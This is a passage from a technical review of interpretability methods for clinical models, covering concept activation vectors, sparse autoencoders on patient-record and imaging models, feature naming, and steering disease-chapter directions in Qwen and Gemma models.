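But a classifier's weights w become M⁻ᵀw, and the derivative along them can change sign. If the gradient is g = (3, −1) and w = (1, 2), the derivative is 3·1 − 1·2 = 1 before scaling w to length one. Halving the second coordinate of every hidden state doubles the second entry of both vectors, so the derivative becomes 3·1 − 2·4 = −5. The network makes the same predictions and the classifier separates the patients as before, but the concept now appears to lower the score instead of raising it.

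Pahde and colleagues tested this on artificial pictures of ten kinds of bird, each defined by one part, such as its wings or beak. All other parts were random, so a network had to use the defining part, and that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks they tried when the directions were differences of means, but in only one when the directions were classifier weights.

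In another experiment, they added a timestamp to some photographs of melanoma and then retrained a network to stop using the timestamp's direction. The share of the prediction attributed to the timestamp fell from 62 to 26 percent with the difference of means, but only to 54 percent with the best classifier direction. They still consider classifier weights better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image. Neither kind of direction fully separates a concept from others that occur with it, so an analyst who wants the derivative for diabetes alone still needs matched patients.

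### Scores that change from run to run

TCAV scores also depend on the choice of random controls. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that the variances of the CAV and of the sensitivity both fall roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random controls. The TCAV score, however, may keep varying however many controls are used, because it depends only on the sign of each sensitivity.

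This is easiest to see when the model's score is a linear function of the hidden state. The gradient is then the same for every patient, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. If the true sensitivity is zero, sampling noise determines which, so a single TCAV score of 1 can arise by chance however many patients the analyst includes.

In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) replace the sign with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about one half. They also advise using all the examples to compute one precise CAV, instead of dividing them among many noisy CAVs and averaging the scores. Mincu and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because they reported the size of the sensitivity. But they took the derivative of the predicted probability p, which equals the derivative of the raw score multiplied by p(1 − p). The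 same effect on the raw score therefore looks about 25 times smaller for a patient with a predicted risk of 99 percent than for one at 50 percent.

In a 2025 clinical test, Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the instability of the CAVs themselves on chest X-rays from MIMIC's Boston hospital. They took the concepts from the radiologists' reports and built each CAV repeatedly with new random controls. With a standard linear classifier, CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.46, which is an angle of about 63 degrees. With their version of the difference of means, the cosine was 0.79 and the accuracy was practically the same (0.72, compared with 0.71 for the classifier). Part of that advantage comes from the test's design, because the concept images stayed the same in every repetition. Drawing new patients with the concept as well would be a harder test, and closer to the conditions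 at a second hospital.

Other repairs target the disagreement between layers. *GCAV* (2025) merges the CAVs from all layers into one, which makes the scores much more consistent. It is less clear that this makes them more accurate, since the layers may really process a concept differently. Some recent work on intensive-care records does not choose concepts in advance. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), for example, learns a dictionary of features from a MIMIC-III model that predicts death. It reports that the high-risk features capture several states, including acute kidney injury.

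## Sparse autoencoders trained on clinical models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from the embeddings without labels, and researchers then look for a medical name for each one, whereas a CAV starts from a chosen concept. Naming these directions raises the same difficulties as naming axes, but on a larger scale. A second training run may also produce different directions.

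### How a TopK sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that tries to reproduce a hidden state h from a few directions. Sainsbury and colleagues trained one at each of ten points in FlatASCEND, the 14.5-million-parameter model of coded records. The SAE's encoder gives each of 3,072 features a score, and the TopK step sets all but the K highest scores to zero, with K = 16 here:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}},\; K)$$

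The scores that remain are the features' activations. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds up the results:

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, scaled to length one. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss ‖h − ĥ‖², while the clinical model stays frozen. The limit K prevents the SAE from simply copying the 384 numbers in h, which its 3,072 features could otherwise do easily. The SAE can therefore reconstruct h well only if its directions fit combinations of those numbers that occur often.

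Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first rises with troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and the second rises with the white blood cell count. The SAE has a troponin feature with direction (1, 0), a white-cell feature with direction (0, 1) and a combined feature with direction (0.6, 0.8). Each feature's score is the dot product of the hidden state with that feature's direction, and K is 1.

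A patient at (3, 4) scores 3 for troponin, 4 for white cells and 5 for the combination. With K = 1, only the combined feature stays active, and the decoder returns 5 · (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so the loss is zero. Without the combined feature, the white-cell feature would stay active and the decoder would return (0, 4), with a loss of 9. Training therefore favours a combined feature if such patients are common. But if K were 2, the two separate features could reproduce this patient exactly. So whether a dictionary contains "high troponin with high white count" depends partly on K, not just on how the clinical model represents patients.

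The cutoff can also separate patients who are almost identical. A patient at (2.1, 1) scores 2.10 on the troponin feature and 2.06 on the combined one, while a patient at (2, 1.1) scores 2.00 and 2.08. With K = 1, they have no active feature in common. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 by rewording texts without changing their meaning. Features that were active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs stayed active after a rewording 64.5 percent of the time when K was 32, but only 49.7 percent when K was 128, even though the larger K gave better reconstructions. A feature for an uncommon disease could become inactive in the same way when a second doctor describes the same patient.

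### How features get their names

Researchers name a feature by looking for what the inputs that activate it most have in common, usually with a language model. The top inputs on almost any direction have something in common, so the name needs a further test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical one. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of its top passages. A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and judged which ones did. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5.

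This score measures how well the name predicts the feature's activation, which depends on the encoder. It does not directly test the decoder's direction, which is what researchers usually mean by "the direction for sepsis".

In *TRAIL-UKB*, Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026) checked feature names against explicit rules. They trained a small model on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 participants in UK Biobank, a long-term British health study, then trained an SAE with 4,096 features on each of the model's two layers. For each feature, they used a search program to look for a short rule that predicted when the feature was active, such as "the diagnosis is appendicitis and the patient is 30 or younger". On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the median rule scored 0.70 on held-out patients. A language model named the features without seeing the rules and rated its confidence in each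 name. Its confidence tracked the rule scores, with a median of 1.00 for the features whose names it was most sure of and 0.56 for those whose names it called plausible but uncertain.

Clinicians' ratings are harder to interpret. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, four clinicians rated 30 feature names, and their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. A language model also compared explanations of individual predictions that used the named features with explanations based on a list of important inputs. It chose the named version as better at reasoning about clinical concepts in 33 of 50 cases, and the list in 15. Without the names, the feature-based explanations were no longer clearly preferred. The names therefore provided much of the advantage, and a fluent medical name may persuade a reader even if it describes the feature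 badly.

### FlatASCEND's features from layer 0 to layer 6

Sainsbury and colleagues found that features in FlatASCEND become broader in deeper layers. The table gives their results for the outpatient dataset INSPECT, where an event type is, for example, "metformin" or "blood sodium in the third of five bands".

| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on a single event type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
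| Average number of event types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features active in only one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Variance that the SAE reproduces | 100% | 84.8% |

The categories are coarse groups such as laboratory tests, drugs and diagnoses. Few layer-6 features activate within only one category, but 92.2 percent get more than half of their activation from a single category. Sainsbury and colleagues point out that this is weaker than representing a single concept. The percentage also needs a baseline, because if laboratory tests made up 60 percent of all events, a feature that activated at random would get about 60 percent of its activation from them and would also pass the threshold.

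The example features are more suggestive. Feature 2187, from the MIMIC-IV version of layer 6, is most active on the highest band of troponin, and also responds to high white cell counts and electrolyte replacement. It predicted death better than any other single feature. Feature 696 responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors combine to sedate patients on ventilators. Since these drugs belong to three different classes, the feature seems to represent a treatment pattern rather than a drug.

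Sainsbury and colleagues picked such examples from features that were highly concentrated in one category, so they aren't typical. Troponin readings account for only 30 percent of feature 2187's activation, and a short name leaves out much of the rest. The feature might represent heart damage with inflammation, or it might be a compact summary of results that very sick patients tend to have together, like the combined feature in the two-coordinate example.

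### An AUC of 0.997 that reflects leakage

To see how much clinical information the features retain, Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each feature's activation over a patient's events and trained a logistic classifier on these averages to predict death. They did the same with the original 384-dimensional hidden states, called the dense embedding, and with counts of codes.

| Records used | SAE features | Dense embedding | Counts of codes |
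|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, first 48 hours | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| MIMIC-IV, full stay | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.945 |
| eICU-CRD, first 48 hours | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| eICU-CRD, full stay | 0.998 | 0.967 | 0.855 |
| INSPECT, first year, death within three years | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

The full-stay results are very high because they use information that would not exist at the time of a real prediction. When a patient dies in hospital, the last part of the record contains orders for comfort care, the withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory values of a dying person. A classifier given these events detects a death already under way. Even the code counts improve from 0.864 to 0.945 with the full stay, so the leak is in the records themselves.

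SAE features may benefit most because one feature can isolate a few decisive events that averaging over dense states would dilute. A simpler possible explanation is that a single feature could detect the event that marks death, if that event was still in the sequences that FlatASCEND processed. Sainsbury and colleagues removed it from the code counts, but they do not describe removing it from the sequences.

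With only the first 48 hours of data from MIMIC-IV, the SAE features performed worse than code counts. The dictionary reproduced about 90 percent of the variance in that layer but discarded useful information. On eICU-CRD, the features performed nearly as well as the dense embedding, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The INSPECT comparison rests on only 41 deaths. Similar doubts exist about SAE features in language models. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Are sparse autoencoders useful?*, a 2025 case study of probing by Kantamneni and colleagues, as one of the studies that found poor generalisation across tasks.

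*CADENCE* (Duan, Naik and colleagues, 2026) got a better result with a model of electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Classifiers trained on 8,192 SAE features had an average AUC of 0.946 for 16 diagnoses, compared with 0.929 for the dense embedding. However, the researchers took each SAE feature's maximum over the recording but averaged the dense embedding. They chose the maximum because averaging dilutes brief events such as an extra heartbeat, so this mismatch could explain some or all of the difference in AUC.

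They also compared single features with single coordinates of the dense embedding. The best feature for each diagnosis had an average AUC of 0.88, and the best coordinate 0.78. But they searched 8,192 features and only 768 coordinates. Coordinates are also a weak baseline, because a concept need not lie along any of them. The best of 8,192 random directions would be a fairer baseline.

### Separating a feature from the codes it responds to

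If a feature is active on a diagnosis, it will also correlate with everything that usually accompanies that diagnosis. To see whether a feature represents more than the code itself, Antal and colleagues calculated what its codes alone would predict:

$$Q_f(b) = \sum_t \pi_{ft}\, B_t(b)$$

Here π_ft is the share of feature f's total activation that falls on code t, and B_t(b) is the share of that code's occurrences in the whole cohort that fall in context b. Q_f(b) is therefore the share of the feature's activation expected in context b if activation depended only on the code.

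One feature had 98.6 percent of its activation on acid reflux. If the feature tracked reflux alone, about 31 percent of its activation would have come from patients who also had a record of gastritis or duodenitis (inflammation of the stomach or upper bowel). The actual share was 99.6 percent, so the feature represents reflux in patients with gastritis or duodenitis. The researchers confirmed this by inserting an earlier gastritis diagnosis into 128 histories where the feature was inactive on reflux. The feature became active in 98.4 percent of them.

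Another feature had no medical meaning. Almost all of its activation fell on self-reported diagnoses, most of them dated 1 July, which the database had apparently filled in when the real date was unknown. Changing the dates of these diagnoses to 15 June switched the feature off, and changing the dates of other diagnoses to 1 July switched it on in 90.6 percent of cases. Someone who saw only the diagnoses that activated the feature most might well have given it a medical name.

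The comparison with expected context accounts for what comes with the codes, but not for every confounder. For example, reflux patients with gastritis may also have had more endoscopies, and the feature could partly reflect those procedures. The model's input contained only the first record of each diagnosis, with no treatments or test results, so such confounders could affect the feature only through other diagnoses and dates.

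### Syndromes and future diseases

*Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for larger clinical patterns in a model trained on MIMIC-IV. A language model interpreted the features, and the study concludes that they form a system of clinical categories different from the ICD. It also reports that some single features are candidate matches for known syndromes, and that the model builds these from simpler features in earlier layers. As evidence, the study found that feature activations agreed with held-out ICD-based phenotypes. Activation patching, which replaces part of the model's internal state during a run, also had measurable effects on later features in the pairs tested.

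Agreement with held-out phenotypes is good evidence of readout, and patching adds evidence that one feature influences another. Neither proves that a syndrome is a natural unit in the model. The findings in a syndrome tend to occur together, and a limit on the number of active features (K) favours combining such findings into one feature. If raising K split the syndrome feature into its parts, the unit would come more from the dictionary than from the model. The claim about a different system of categories needs a similar check, because a second dictionary trained on the same model might group the findings differently.

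*Glyph* used SAE features to search for early signs of disease. It trained separate SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients, and obtained 4,285 features. It then tested each feature against 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years after the scan. This made 604,185 tests, so it required a p-value below 0.05/604,185, or about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸. Of the associations tested, 4,463 passed, involving 397 features.

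The developers then applied the same SAEs to other patients without retraining. In a separate internal group, 69.3 percent of the associations held, as did 74.3 percent at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7 percent of those based on scans and reports held. One feature, which they named liver cirrhosis and varices, predicted later liver cancer in all four groups. An increase of one standard deviation in the feature multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.64 to 2.55.

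This is strong evidence that fixed directions can carry information about future disease across hospitals, but weaker evidence that the features are named correctly. The cirrhosis feature also predicted 38 other outcomes, including kidney disease, respiratory disease and infections. Cirrhosis can cause many of these, but general poor health would produce a similar pattern, which would also replicate at every hospital. In Glyph, adjusting for measured confounders weakened the associations known to reflect general illness.

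They also report that associations based on diagnosis codes replicated less often (49.1 percent in the internal group and 63.9 percent at the second site). That comparison favours Glyph because they chose the 141 diseases whose onset the embeddings predicted best. Every site used the same SAEs, so the replication also doesn't test whether a new training run would find the same 397 features.

### Partly random dictionaries

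Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE performs when parts of it cannot learn. They used the language model Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 73,728 features. In one baseline they froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder's. In a milder version they let the decoder learn but required each direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table shows the results for one common type of SAE. Probing means identifying a concept, such as the topic of a news story, from a single feature. Editing means changing one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

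| Dictionary | Variance reproduced | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 in the naming test, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. Good scores on these tests are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

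However, the near-tie depends heavily on the milder baseline, whose "nearly random" directions could still learn to align substantially with a concept. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any concept at a right angle to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the encoder was completely random, only about 30 percent of the features scored above 0.7 in the naming test.

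No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of the method itself, which seems fair.

Their experiment with artificial data raises a more serious problem for medicine. They built 100-dimensional states from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each reproduced about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. An SAE trained on patient records might also reconstruct the embeddings well and still miss most rare diseases. The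 artificial task packed more directions into each dimension than FlatASCEND's dictionary does, so the losses on patient records could be smaller.

*Beyond Label Attention* (2024), an early clinical study that used SAEs to explain a model that assigns ICD codes to notes, had already encountered the weakness of these evaluations. The researchers decided that their first SAEs were badly trained and retrained them. The first SAEs had learned partly from padding, the filler that makes texts equally long, and had many irrelevant features. The researchers were surprised that the methods they compared ranked in the same order of explainability before and after the retraining.

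Antal and colleagues compared several ways of describing a hidden state by a few active directions, with random directions among their baselines. They also searched for rules to predict when each direction was active.

| Directions | Variance left unexplained | Median rule score |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.2% | 0.70 |
| Raw coordinates above a threshold | 80.9% | 0.75 |
| Principal components above a threshold | 78.6% | 0.64 |
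| Features from another dictionary method | 7.5% | 0.30 |
| Random directions | 67.2% | 0.22 |

SAE features clearly beat random directions here, both in reconstruction and in how well a rule could describe them. Rules described raw coordinates slightly better than SAE features, but the raw coordinates left out most of the information in the hidden state. The random directions had no trained encoder, so they were an easier baseline than those Korznikov and colleagues used.

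### Networks that have learned nothing

All of these baselines decompose a trained model. A different control is to train an ordinary SAE on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model describe each feature and then predict, from the description alone, whether marked words in a text activated it.

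In the larger models, the AUCs for trained and random networks overlapped. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The random networks probably scored above chance because their output still depends on which word they received, so an SAE can learn a feature that detects a single word, which is very easy to describe.

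Coded records may be even more prone to this. An event such as DX:SEPSIS has a medical name before any model processes it, so an SAE on an untrained clinical model could easily produce a "sepsis feature". In FlatASCEND, 45.7 percent of layer-0 features are like this, each detecting a single event type.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. FlatASCEND's rise from 2.9 to 29.9 event types per feature resembles the trained pattern. However, broad features alone do not prove that a model has learned abstractions, because the control with meaningless word vectors also had a wide spread.

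Sainsbury and colleagues do not report training an SAE on an untrained copy of FlatASCEND, although the model is small enough that this would take little compute. The comparison might well distinguish the trained model from the untrained copy, since trained and random networks were easier to tell apart among the smallest Pythia models.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a medical image model, DINOv3, a general one, and an untrained copy of BiomedParse with random weights. Some SAEs reproduced more than 90 percent of the variance in the untrained copy's embeddings, about as much as in the trained BiomedParse's.

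SAE features from the untrained network classified anatomy with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.65. The best SAE on the trained BiomedParse reached about 0.82, which is 90.2 percent of the dense embedding's AUC of 0.907. This is good evidence that training put anatomical information into the embeddings in a form that SAE features preserve. The evidence doesn't extend to diagnoses, because the dataset excludes pathological cases.

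Wesp and colleagues also scored how consistently a feature's top images showed the same few organs. Depending on the SAE's settings, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.39 for BiomedParse and from 0.04 to 0.20 for the untrained copy, so the two ranges overlap. DINOv3 scored higher overall, from 0.36 to 0.71.

For the naming test, a language model that can process images described 100 features from each trained model, and a separate run tried to pick the right description for each feature from five options. It ranked the correct one first for 70 BiomedParse features and 83 DINOv3 features, compared with the 20 expected from guessing. The researchers left the untrained network out of this test because they thought it lacked meaningful structure. But the results for Pythia suggest that an untrained network might do surprisingly well on naming in particular.

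### Features that change from run to run

Two SAEs trained on the same hidden states can learn different dictionaries if they start from different random values. In layer 6 of FlatASCEND, 21 percent of features recurred across SAEs at a cosine above 0.7, compared with the 30 percent that Paulo and Belrose reported for language models in 2025. Sainsbury and colleagues suggest that FlatASCEND's small size and vocabulary explain the difference. Recurrence fell with depth, from 42.3 percent in layer 0 to 19.8 percent in layer 9.

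A cosine of 0.7 is stronger evidence of a real match when the effective dimension is higher. Matching picks the closest of thousands of candidates, which can be quite close by chance. If 3,072 random directions are spread evenly over 384 dimensions, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine of about 0.17 with it. With only 20 dimensions, that cosine rises to about 0.68. Matching the real features to random directions with the same covariance would show how much of the 21 percent is due to chance.

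Antal and colleagues found more stable features in the UK Biobank model. Among features with at least 100 activations, 53 percent recurred in at least two of three runs and 36.8 percent in all three. They matched features by their activations, codes and rules as well as their directions, so the figures are not directly comparable with FlatASCEND's. In the study of Temporal Island SAEs, matched features from separate training runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 and shared 77 percent of their clinical variables.

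Dictionaries can still be useful when few of their features recur across training runs. Several dictionaries can reproduce the same states about equally well, and Sainsbury and colleagues found that their main conclusions seemed to hold in the runs they examined. But low recurrence undermines claims about individual features. If a "troponin with high white count" feature appears in only one run of three, it is hard to argue that the clinical model represents patients in those terms.

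The most stable features tend to be the least informative. In the UK Biobank model, 67 percent of the features that simply indicate a certain diagnosis recurred in all three runs, while features that depend on a patient's other diagnoses mostly recurred less often. A researcher who reports a feature for a syndrome should therefore check whether that feature recurs. Antal and colleagues checked the five features they discuss in detail, including reflux with gastritis and the 1 July artefact, and all five appeared in every run.

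## Changing a direction and watching the model's output

Probes and sparse autoencoders read a model's hidden states without changing them. To test whether the model uses a direction, researchers change the state along it, let the rest of the network run and record the effect on the output. The directional derivative in the kidney-injury study predicts the effect of a tiny change like this, while the interventions below are large enough to change an answer.

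### Steering and ablation

Let h be the hidden state at one layer and v̂ the proposed direction, scaled to length one. Steering adds a chosen amount α of the direction, and ablation removes the state's whole projection onto it:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\,\hat v, \qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) adds difference-of-means vectors to a model's states to make it produce impaired language, and removes the projection onto those vectors from a deliberately damaged model's states to see whether its language recovers.

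Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change the output, while ablation tests whether the output depends on it. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a model represents heart failure along two directions, ablating one may not change the output, even though steering along it does.

In the three-dimensional example, the risk score was the first coordinate minus the second. Patient A, at (4, 1, 2), has a projection of 4 onto the heart failure direction u. Ablation moves A to (4/3, −5/3, 2/3) and leaves the score at 3. If the score were instead the sum of the first two coordinates, ablation would lower it from 5 to −1/3.

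Part of that fall would come from the method, because ablation to zero gives A a lower projection than any patient in the example has. The two patients without heart failure have an average projection of 2, and moving A to that value instead gives a score of 2.3.

### Seventeen disease chapters in eleven language models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues steered five Qwen and six Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,617 discharge summaries, with at most 1,000 from each of 17 disease chapters. They built the directions and chose settings on half of the notes, then measured the results on the other half. For models with 27 billion parameters or more, they used about half as many notes.

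To build a chapter's direction, they encoded each note's average hidden state with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They averaged the feature activations z over the notes in chapter C and over all other notes, then used the decoder to turn the difference into a vector in the model's own space:

$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar z_C - \bar z_{\text{rest}})$$

This is closely related to an ordinary difference of means. If μ is the average hidden state of a group and ē is the average of what the SAE fails to reconstruct, then

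$$v_C = (\mu_C - \mu_{\text{rest}}) - (\bar e_C - \bar e_{\text{rest}})$$

The two directions therefore differ only in the part that the SAE leaves out.

The chapters could be predicted well from the states. The best single feature for a chapter had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 on held-out notes in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes that used the whole state reached 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models. However, the notes included the "Discharge Diagnosis" section, so a feature could have a high AUC by responding to the name of a disease. The AUCs were also nearly as high in the earliest layers as in later ones, which fits that explanation.

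Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative rather than to isolated terms. In their specificity test, few of a chapter's ten best features became active on notes from the neighbouring chapter (0.3 to 0.6 in the Qwen models) or on non-clinical sentences (at most 0.016). A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated only 2.0 to 2.7 of the ten.

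The low number for bare diagnoses is weak support for this, because a feature has far more chances to become active in a long note than in a three-word label. Notes from the neighbouring chapter are a fairer comparison. The study gives the count for a chapter's own notes as ten by design, but the AUCs suggest it is lower. A feature that was active on every note in its own chapter and on 6 percent of the neighbour's would separate the two chapters with an AUC of at least 0.94. Most of the best features scored below that against all other chapters together, so they probably miss some of their own notes or respond to chapters further away.

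To check stability, the researchers trained a new SAE on one medical model. Its chapter directions had an average cosine of 0.835 with those from the original SAE, and every chapter's cosine was above 0.78. The chapter directions recurred much more reliably than single features did in FlatASCEND, but some of the agreement follows from the method, since both SAEs approximate the same difference of means.

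### Steering towards the correct letter

For the steering test, the models read a discharge summary and chose the chapter of the principal diagnosis from 17 lettered options. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added the direction for the summary's true chapter at the last position of the prompt and measured how much the probability of the correct letter rose. They tried every layer and strengths from −100 to 100, picked the best combination on the first half of the summaries and measured its effect on the second half.

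Of the four controls described, the permuted-label control shuffles the chapter labels before building the directions, and the wrong-chapter control adds the direction of a different chapter, which should not help. A third control uses random directions of the same length to show the effect of any disturbance of that size.

The last control checks whether a chapter direction could make a letter more likely without any medical content. A language model converts its final state into probabilities with a matrix that has one row for each possible token. Adding the row for the letter H makes H more likely, so a chapter direction might work simply by resembling that row. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the cosine between the chapter directions and the letter rows was 0.003, and adding the rows at the same layer did not reproduce the effect. The effect must therefore pass through later layers that connect a disease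 chapter with its letter. Since the directions came from notes rather than lettered options, this is good evidence that the model uses them as medical content. Shuffling the letters from note to note would make the test stricter.

The table shows the effects in percentage points. The last column subtracts the average effect of random directions. "Base" and "pt" models have had only general pretraining, and "it" models have also been trained to follow instructions.

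| Model | Correct-letter probability before steering | Change with steering (95% interval) | Change minus random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.6% | +6.85 (6.52 to 7.19) | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 46.5% | +5.15 (4.75 to 5.55) | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 42.2% | +6.92 (6.45 to 7.39) | +9.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.1% | +4.06 (3.64 to 4.47) | +5.7 |
| II-Medical-8B (Qwen) | 11.1% | +7.80 (6.95 to 8.67) | +6.4 |
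| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 9.9% | +0.58 (0.53 to 0.62) | +4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 44.3% | +1.54 (1.15 to 1.94) | +1.1 |
| MedGemma-4B-it | 48.3% | +0.57 (0.30 to 0.84) | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-pt | 32.1% | +0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) | +3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 55.3% | +0.14 (−0.05 to 0.36) | 0.0 |
| MedGemma-27B-text-it | 49.6% | +1.93 (1.54 to 2.31) | +2.5 |

The gains on the Qwen models are clear, and negative strengths lowered the probability, as expected if the model uses the direction. II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for about 98 percent of notes, although its internal states separated the chapters very well. Steering moved it towards the right answers, which suggests that its errors come from how it converts its states into letters.

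The Gemma results are much weaker. Two intervals include zero, and on two models the chapter directions did no better than random ones. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the negative value for MedGemma-4B-it to its SAE, which came from the parent model.

The differences in the last column can also be misleading. On Gemma-3-4B-pt, random directions lowered the correct-letter probability by 3.5 points, while the chapter directions raised it by about 0.6. Most of the 4.1-point difference therefore comes from the drop caused by the random directions, and a direction with no effect would have scored 3.5. Each model also had only three or four random directions, and with three, a meaningless direction would score higher than all of them by chance one time in four.

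Vaidyanathan and colleagues report no numbers for the permuted-label and wrong-chapter controls in this task. The permuted-label control would have been especially informative, because an offset between two shuffled groups of notes may be more likely to affect the output than a direction drawn evenly from all dimensions. As with cosines, directions drawn that way are an easy baseline to beat.

The published prompt also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, it lists circulatory diseases as 460–519, which is the ICD-9 range for respiratory diseases. It has no option for injuries. If the experiments used the prompt as published, some of the models' errors were reasonable, and steering may have worked partly by making the models rely more on the chapter name than on the code range.

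### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

The chapters were about equally readable at every depth, but steering worked only at some depths. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the difference between the weakest and strongest steering results was 28.3 percentage points in the most responsive layers but only 2.2 points around the layer with the highest AUC. In all five Qwen models, the best layer for steering differed from the best layer for reading and was about 60 to 85 percent of the way through the network.

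For a small push, the model's score changes by approximately α times the directional derivative along v̂, which depends on how later layers process the state. The AUC depends only on how far apart the groups lie compared with the spread within them, so the score change and the AUC can peak in different layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly argues that difference-of-means steering can fail even when a concept is present in a layer, if the concept's direction does not align with the output matrix, which performs the final conversion into words. Such alignment isn't always necessary, since the chapter directions changed the answer while lying almost at right angles to the letter rows.

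Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that steering works best in later layers because those layers determine how the model expresses its answer. This fits the Qwen models but not the Gemma models, where steering worked best in layers 2 to 11 of at least 34.

The fixed strengths may explain the difference. Hidden states tend to get longer with depth, so a push of 100 is relatively large in an early layer and small in a late one. All six Gemma models did best at 100, the highest strength tested, so a stronger push might have worked better. In a later experiment, the typical difference between chapters was 18.1 units long in Qwen3-8B-Base and 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B-it. A push of 30 is therefore 1.7 times the typical difference in the Qwen model, while a push of 100 is only 0.15 times the typical difference in the Gemma model. The Gemma results may be weak because the push was too small, although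 it was large enough for random directions to harm both pretrained Gemma models.

At a strength of 30 in Qwen3-8B-Base, the SAE direction raised the probability of the correct letter by 3.8 points, while the plain difference of means lowered it by 0.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest that the plain difference includes components that accompany a chapter but play no part in the model's computation. Given the formula for v_C, any harmful component must be in what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

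### Free-text diagnoses and clinicians' preferences

Choosing a letter is an artificial task, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues also steered three models as the models generated free-text diagnoses. They scaled the steering to each model's natural difference between chapters and applied it at every token. On 1,624 held-out notes per model, steering towards the true chapter increased the number of diagnoses in the correct chapter by 1.1 per hundred cases for Qwen3-8B-Base, 2.3 for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and 1.2 for Gemma-3-4B-it. Random directions did not help, and directions for the wrong chapter made the diagnoses worse.

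This is the study's best evidence of specificity, because it includes the wrong-chapter control. However, the effects are small, and the result for Gemma alone is not significant (p = 0.08). Judging from the published counts, steering corrected about 46 of Qwen3-8B-Base's diagnoses and made about 28 correct ones wrong. The researchers also had to supply the correct chapter. They justify this by noting that a hospital usually knows a patient's department, but patients in one department don't all have diagnoses from the same chapter.

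Plain text may be a better way to give a model this information. When the letter task's prompt assigned the model the specialty that matched the note, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 11.2 points across ten models. The projection onto the chapter's direction also rose. Assigning the wrong specialty had little effect on accuracy.

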